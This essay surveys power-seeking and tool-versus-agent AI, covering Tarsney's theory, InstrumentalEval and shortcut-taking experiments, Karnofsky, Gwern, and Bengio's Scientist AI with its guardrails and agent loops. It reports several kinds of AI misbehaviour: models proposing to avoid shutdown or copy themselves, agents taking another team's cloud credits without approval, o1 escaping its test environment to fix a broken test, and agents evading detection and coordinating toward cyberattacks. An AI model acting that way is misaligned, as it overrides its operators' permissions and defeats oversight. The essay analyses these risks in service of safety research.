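A good plan might involve gaining power because power is useful for most goals. The philosopher Christian Tarsney examines this idea mathematically in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). In his model, an agent chooses between paths that lead to further choices and chance events. It has more power on a path where it can bring about a larger set of probability distributions over the final outcomes. Tarsney gives the agent random preferences and assumes that it always maximizes expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If one path's set contains everything in another's and more, the agent is more likely to take that path. This holds even if the larger set contains the smaller one only after some outcomes are swapped.

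But it is often impossible to say which path offers more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and the agent can either eliminate one, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise one to a probability of 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and likes all the others equally should eliminate the one it hates, because raising another would still leave a 1/12 chance of getting it. An agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care about the rest should raise the one it wants to 1/4, because eliminating another would raise it only to 1/9. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose in every such case.

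Near-absolute power is different, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can get what it wants, whatever that is. Tarsney concludes that the theory may be only slightly informative about AI in a world of many rivals, where seeking power has significant downsides, and more informative about AI with a good chance of total control.

Tarsney's agents have preferences and Veedrac's model has none, but the result still applies, because the best plan for a given goal is the plan a perfect agent with that goal would choose, no matter who writes it down. The agents' random preferences are a bigger obstacle to applying the result. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and people's requests are certainly not random.

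### Tests on current models

Researchers have also tested whether models propose ways to gain or keep power, such as avoiding shutdown or copying themselves. One such test, InstrumentalEval, has 76 scenarios in which the model is asked for text, as it is in the story. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) found that adding a short passage to each prompt greatly changed how often a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 proposed such things. The rate was 81.7% when the model was told to put finishing its objective first and stay able to act, and 2.8% when it was told to be open and comply with overrides.

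*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 versions of a small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on the same 76 scenarios. The versions were saved at different points in the model's later training, most of them during a stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. If training for results pushes models toward power, power-seeking answers should become more common. They rose from 19 of the 76 scenarios before preference training and reinforcement learning to 35 early in the reinforcement stage, then fell to 9 by the end. The two AI judges rating the answers agreed on only 55% of them at the peak, so the size of the rise is uncertain. The fall could be partly an artifact of the 1,024-token limit on responses, because a model that had learned to reason at greater length might have run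 out of room before it proposed anything.

Tests that let models act are more realistic. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office-style computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking cloud credits from another team without approval. Each model did each task three times under each of eight conditions. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

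The differences between conditions matter more here than the average. When the official procedure worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, models took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, this rose to 37 of 210. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. Models took an allowed shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it was useless than when it was useful. In most of the cases the researchers could confirm from the records, the model had tried the official procedure first. They found no direct evidence of strategic planning against users. These results look a lot like Veedrac's account, in which a model "is reaching for what works".

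Azarm and Wei (2026), in *SysAdmin*, put models in charge of a simulated Linux system and estimated power-seeking rates of 0 to about 5% per model. Their method caught every case when they explicitly prompted models to seek power, so it probably missed little. All these rates are for tasks with an ordinary solution or a small shortcut. Bensinger's claim is about tasks so hard that only drastic plans would succeed, and none of the experiments included such tasks.

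### Amodei's criticism

The low rates fit Amodei's criticism of the argument that AI will inevitably seek power. Amodei thinks the argument mistakes "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof, and that people who don't build AI underestimate how often neat stories about AI turn out wrong. The argument assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one goal by whatever means work best. Like Marks and colleagues, he thinks models learn many humanlike personas instead, and he adds that later training can teach them how to do a task as well as what to achieve. He still considers the risk real, because training has unpredictable results, some of which could be both coherent and destructive.

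A reader on LessWrong replied that power-seeking is a feature of competition, visible in markets and computer security, whatever today's models are like. The reader argued that an AI that didn't seek power would be too weak to do what people want, and that even if it were strong enough, somebody could build a stronger one that did seek power. Another reader doubted this, saying that a programming agent could understand that taking over the world would help it finish a program and still only write the program, because training had shaped it to write code and not to maximize the chance that code gets written.

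Amodei is criticizing claims about what AI will want, but his point about means also applies to a model that wants nothing. A model that has learned how people normally do things will often give a familiar answer when a better one exists. Veedrac's argument depends on models giving the best answer they can find, and it gets stronger as developers reward results with less regard for how a model gets them.

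### Whether someone would run it

The user in the story reads the script and refuses to run it. A commenter replied that "someone is going to run that code", and that someone could build a tool to run it at the press of a button. Veedrac agreed that people were already running code from GPT-3 but saw no existential risk in that. Veedrac also didn't want "never run a model's code" to be the only lesson readers took away. Text can affect the world in many ways, and code is just a quick and precise one.

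People have since built many such tools, and the agents that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested routinely run their own commands. This makes the last premise the easiest to accept for answers in general. It is harder to accept for catastrophic answers, because people will turn down a plan that looks dangerous, if they look at it. The paperclip script is short enough to read in a minute, but nobody can read every command an agent runs in a day. And refusal only works if nearly everyone refuses. If only one user in 100,000 would run such a script, a model with 100 million users would have 1,000 who would.

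## What follows for AI that only advises or predicts

In 2012, ten years before Veedrac's story, Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why the charity evaluator GiveWell would not recommend donating to Yudkowsky's institute. Karnofsky, then GiveWell's co-executive director, objected in part that the institute neglected the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. If you don't like the route, you can ignore it or change the settings, and the program has no reason to trick you into taking it.

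Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that first calculate which action, A, would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then executes A, while a tool shows the user a summary of the calculation, including what A is and what it would probably cause. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can choose to build a tool. Karnofsky thought nearly all software already worked this way and that much more intelligent AI could too. Some people had told him that competitors would build agents anyway to gain power quickly. He answered that anyone that reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theories, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

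In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to picturing advanced AI as the mind of a single rational agent. He expected a growing range of AI services, in which agents would be one product among many and would play no special role in driving progress.

Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky in 2012 that displaying a plan is harder than it sounds. The full explanation for a chess computer's recommended pawn move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm that by looking at the sequence. Programmers could make the tool favor plans that people understand, but it would then be choosing explanations partly for their effect on people, which is close to what an agent does. Yudkowsky also pointed out that a lot of software acts without human approval, such as the software that corrects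 a car's skid.

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools even if tools are safe. Waiting for human approval slows tools down. If approval takes up half the time of each stock trade, better software can at most double the speed of trading. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent, because they can choose what data to learn from and which experiments to run. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

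One answer to Gwern is that these systems get most of their intelligence from learning to predict fixed data, and that the agent is a fairly small addition. Veedrac makes the same division, but it gives no reason to expect people to leave the agent out.

### Advice that contains an agent

In the story, the explanation is short and accurate and the user never replaces the tool, so neither Yudkowsky's reply nor Gwern's describes what goes wrong. *Tools want to become agents*, an earlier LessWrong post, comes much closer. In its scenario, someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources its owner has. The AI itself is the most useful of those resources, so for almost any goal the best plan would be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan, which could turn the AI into an agent only as a side effect of something complicated.

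A commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would not create an agent, because the agent wouldn't stop. The reply was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. The commenter answered that Google Maps doesn't send you to Timbuktu when you ask for the way to Tunbridge Wells. That is true, but Google Maps can only output routes, while the language model in the story can output any program.

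The post still describes the tool as "motivated" to get people to turn it into an agent. In Veedrac's version, the model needs no such motive and doesn't have to become an agent, because the agent is a separate program that calls it. The model stays a tool in Karnofsky's sense throughout, since it only works out an action, A, and displays it. Here A is to run an agent, which Karnofsky's rule allows because it restricts only what the program does with A.

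### What the user's refusal is worth

A defender of oracles may be relying on any of three safeguards: the model has no wants, a person checks its output, or the operator limits what people may ask. The story gives much stronger reasons to doubt some of these safeguards than others.

In the story, the model supplies the script even though it wants nothing, so a lack of wants is not a sufficient safeguard. It still offers some protection, as Veedrac grants in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, because an intelligent agent that wanted you to run the code could argue, flatter you, or hide the code in something you were bound to run.

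Limiting the questions works poorly. Forbidding the model to call itself did not remove the danger, and neither did asking only for advice about a factory. A strict enough limit, such as allowing only numbers as answers, would work, but it would also remove most of an adviser's usefulness.

In the story, the human check works, because the user reads the script, understands it and declines to run it. But this user is unusually careful, has read the arguments about AI safety, and has only a few lines to read. The commenter who foresaw a tool for running such code at the press of a button was half joking, and had just posted a headline about controlling a computer's terminal in plain English through GPT-3. Veedrac conceded that if GPT-3 had been dangerous, members of the public could not have prevented a disaster by not using it, since anyone could use it.

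Another reader took in the warning and compared the model to a book for summoning demons, but still wanted an agent from it, given a good enough purpose. If they had built the model, they said, they would ask it to design a self-improving agent that carries out what all sentient beings would want if they knew more and had thought it through. They had considered asking for an agent that would first work out how to make itself safe, but rejected this because the agent might destroy the world before it finished.

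Gwern notes that the more people trust a tool, the less they check before acting on its answers, and that a summary can leave out the one drawback that matters. In the story, the user has enjoyed the model for only a few days. After a few years of good advice, the same user might not check the script. The refusal shows that a system without wants is easier to turn down than an agent, which is a real advantage, but it is little evidence of how often people will refuse.

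### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the most prominent current proposal for AI without agency in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They call it Scientist AI because it is supposed to explain the world without trying to change it. Its world model generates theories that could account for the available data, and its inference machine answers questions with probabilities.

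The system weighs its theories by Bayes' rule:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the last term is the probability the theory assigned to the observed data. Shorter theories therefore start with more weight, and theories that predict the data well gain weight. The system answers a question by averaging the theories' predictions, using these weights. If two theories have equal weight, and one implies that a drug will certainly harm you while the other implies that it certainly won't, the system should report a 50% chance of harm. Ordinary training could instead produce a network that is completely confident in either theory, because both fit the data.

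Scientist AI also differs from a language model in what it predicts. A language model learns what people are likely to write. Bengio and colleagues want their system to treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and to estimate separately whether the sentence is true, since the writer might be mistaken or lying.

They say agency has three "pillars": intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances, meaning what a system can do. They think a system needs all three to cause the disasters they worry about. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only state probabilities.

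They acknowledge that an oracle could still come to act as an agent. It affects the world through the people who act on its answers, so if training rewarded it for long-run accuracy, one good strategy would be to make the world more predictable. A prediction can also make itself true. If a trusted forecaster says a bank will fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and cause the failure. If the forecaster says the bank will survive, they may stay calm, and it will. Either forecast would then prove accurate, so even an honest predictor would in effect be choosing what happens to the bank.

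Several of the countermeasures aim to remove that choice. Training fits the system to a fixed set of data, and the effects of its predictions do not feed back into training. In theory each question has exactly one correct probability, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effects. The exception is a question that assumes something the system considers impossible. The correct probability is then zero divided by zero, which any answer would fit, so users have to avoid such questions. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, users can ask what would happen if the system's answer were deleted before anyone saw it. The system also keeps no memory between questions, because an agent needs lasting memory to keep track of its goals.

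One of the theories might still contain a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues reply that an agenda makes a theory longer, and that ten extra bits cut its starting weight by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. But if the longer theory made the data 1,024 times more probable, that would cancel the reduction. The researchers expect an agenda to make predictions worse by taking computation away from predicting, but they say this threat needs more research. The methods for finding and weighing theories also have yet to work at anything like the scale of today's largest models.

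### Whether an oracle is already an agent

Bengio and colleagues accept that people may view even an oracle as an agent that acts indirectly through its users, but they distinguish this from having goals. They say a program that plays chess is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, while a program trained only to classify things accurately is not. A critic pointed out that somebody could train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality. The same network would then be a chess player if people treated its outputs as moves.

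*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Bengio, gives a more formal defense. It argues that a system can predict agents and their actions without being an agent that selects its outputs to achieve goals. This could be right about how the system chooses its outputs without answering the critic's point. The chess classifier doesn't select its ratings to win anything either, but whether it amounts to a player depends on what somebody has connected it to. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent.

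### The paperclip request in 2026

Scientist AI is still under development. Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). LawZero announced its formal safety case in July 2026 with *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million dollars to speed up the work, as Fortin (2026) reported in *ALL IN 2026*.

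*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also changes the design. It keeps the aim of understanding without preferences, but now combines a generator that proposes ideas with a neutral estimator that checks them. The generator matters for the paperclip request because it could have produced the script, which a system that only judges statements could not have done.

Suppose the generator proposes two plans, ordering online and running the script, and you ask the estimator how likely each is to get you 10,000 paperclips by tomorrow. If it gives 97% for the order and 99% for the script, the script ranks higher, even if the estimator is honest, because the script really is more likely to work. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* stresses that its predictor never learns to please anyone or to take part in a conversation, but the model in the story didn't recommend the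 script to please anyone either.

An accurate estimator could also tell you how likely the script is to cause serious harm, which in the story you had to work out by reading the code. Bengio and colleagues propose automating this check, with a second copy of the system as a guardrail that blocks any answer whose probability of harm is too high. If the limit were 1% and the estimate for the script were 3%, you would never see the script. This addresses the main weakness of human review, which is that people get bored or assume that today's answer is fine because yesterday's was. Somebody still has to define harm and set the limit, and the guardrail has to be at least as capable as the system it checks.

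Scientist AI offers much less protection against a user who wants an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe how someone could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do next to reach a goal, have ordinary code carry out the answer, and include the results in the next question. This is almost exactly Veedrac's script. Each question could go to a fresh copy with no memory or wants, because the surrounding code would supply the goal and the record of what had happened so far. A guardrail could block the dangerous steps, but only if the person running the loop left it on. Bengio and colleagues conclude that technical measures can't solve this alone, and they also call for laws and international treaties.

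LawZero's plan still allows for agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes putting any agency the system needs into separate code that people can inspect, and using the predictor to decide what may go ahead. *AI Safety* (2026), which also recommends independent checks, gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch while the predictor forecasts the consequences. This is a sensible way to use a predictor, but it means accepting Veedrac's point that a safe model doesn't make the system around it safe.

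### From thin scripts to trained agents

People began building such systems well before the story. Within weeks of OpenAI offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020, somebody connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself. AutoGPT, a free program released in March 2023, made the idea famous. Users gave it a goal, and it used GPT-4 to break the goal into tasks, search the web, write files and decide what to do next. It often got stuck in loops or lost track of its task, which is roughly the first outcome Veedrac imagined for the script.

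In December 2025, Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab of MIT described recursive language models, which keep a long document outside the model as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code that searches the document, cuts it into pieces and calls a language model on each piece. This let it handle inputs up to about 100 times longer than it could read at once. The method closely resembles the paperclip script, but in their experiments the inner calls could not make further calls, and the researchers supplied the command, so the model didn't have to invent it.

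So Veedrac was right that a thin layer of code around a capable model is enough to make an agent. In the story, the model comes up with the agent and the user refuses it, but in practice people had the idea first and wanted agents. One commenter on the story had wondered whether OpenAI would train its models not to write code that calls itself and looks like an agent. Developers have largely done the reverse and trained models to carry out long tasks with tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that users want agents and selling them makes business sense. A reader of *Tools want to become agents* had asked how to stop people from making a tool more like an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time", and nobody seems to have found a way.

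Such training may also remove the story's first safeguard, that the model doesn't want anything. *Aren't AIs just tools?* gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

People have run agents in very large numbers for more than three years, and none has turned an ordinary request into a self-improving swarm that nobody can stop. In 2023, fragile code was enough to explain this, but it no longer is. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI runs that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and others that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Agents that can do this could keep a few scripts running. More likely explanations are that most requests have a good ordinary answer, that training teaches models to finish a task and stop, and that operators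 limit what agents can access and spend.

Those limits do not always hold. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) discusses recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated toward goals nobody had given them, including cyberattacks. These incidents are far short of the swarm in the story, but much closer to it than AutoGPT was.

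Unlike in the story, where the model never changes and everything around it improves, runaway growth may come from improvements to the models themselves, if it comes at all. AI companies use their models to help build better ones. Genewein and colleagues say the automation of AI research has only just begun, and that nobody knows at what point bottlenecks will slow it down.
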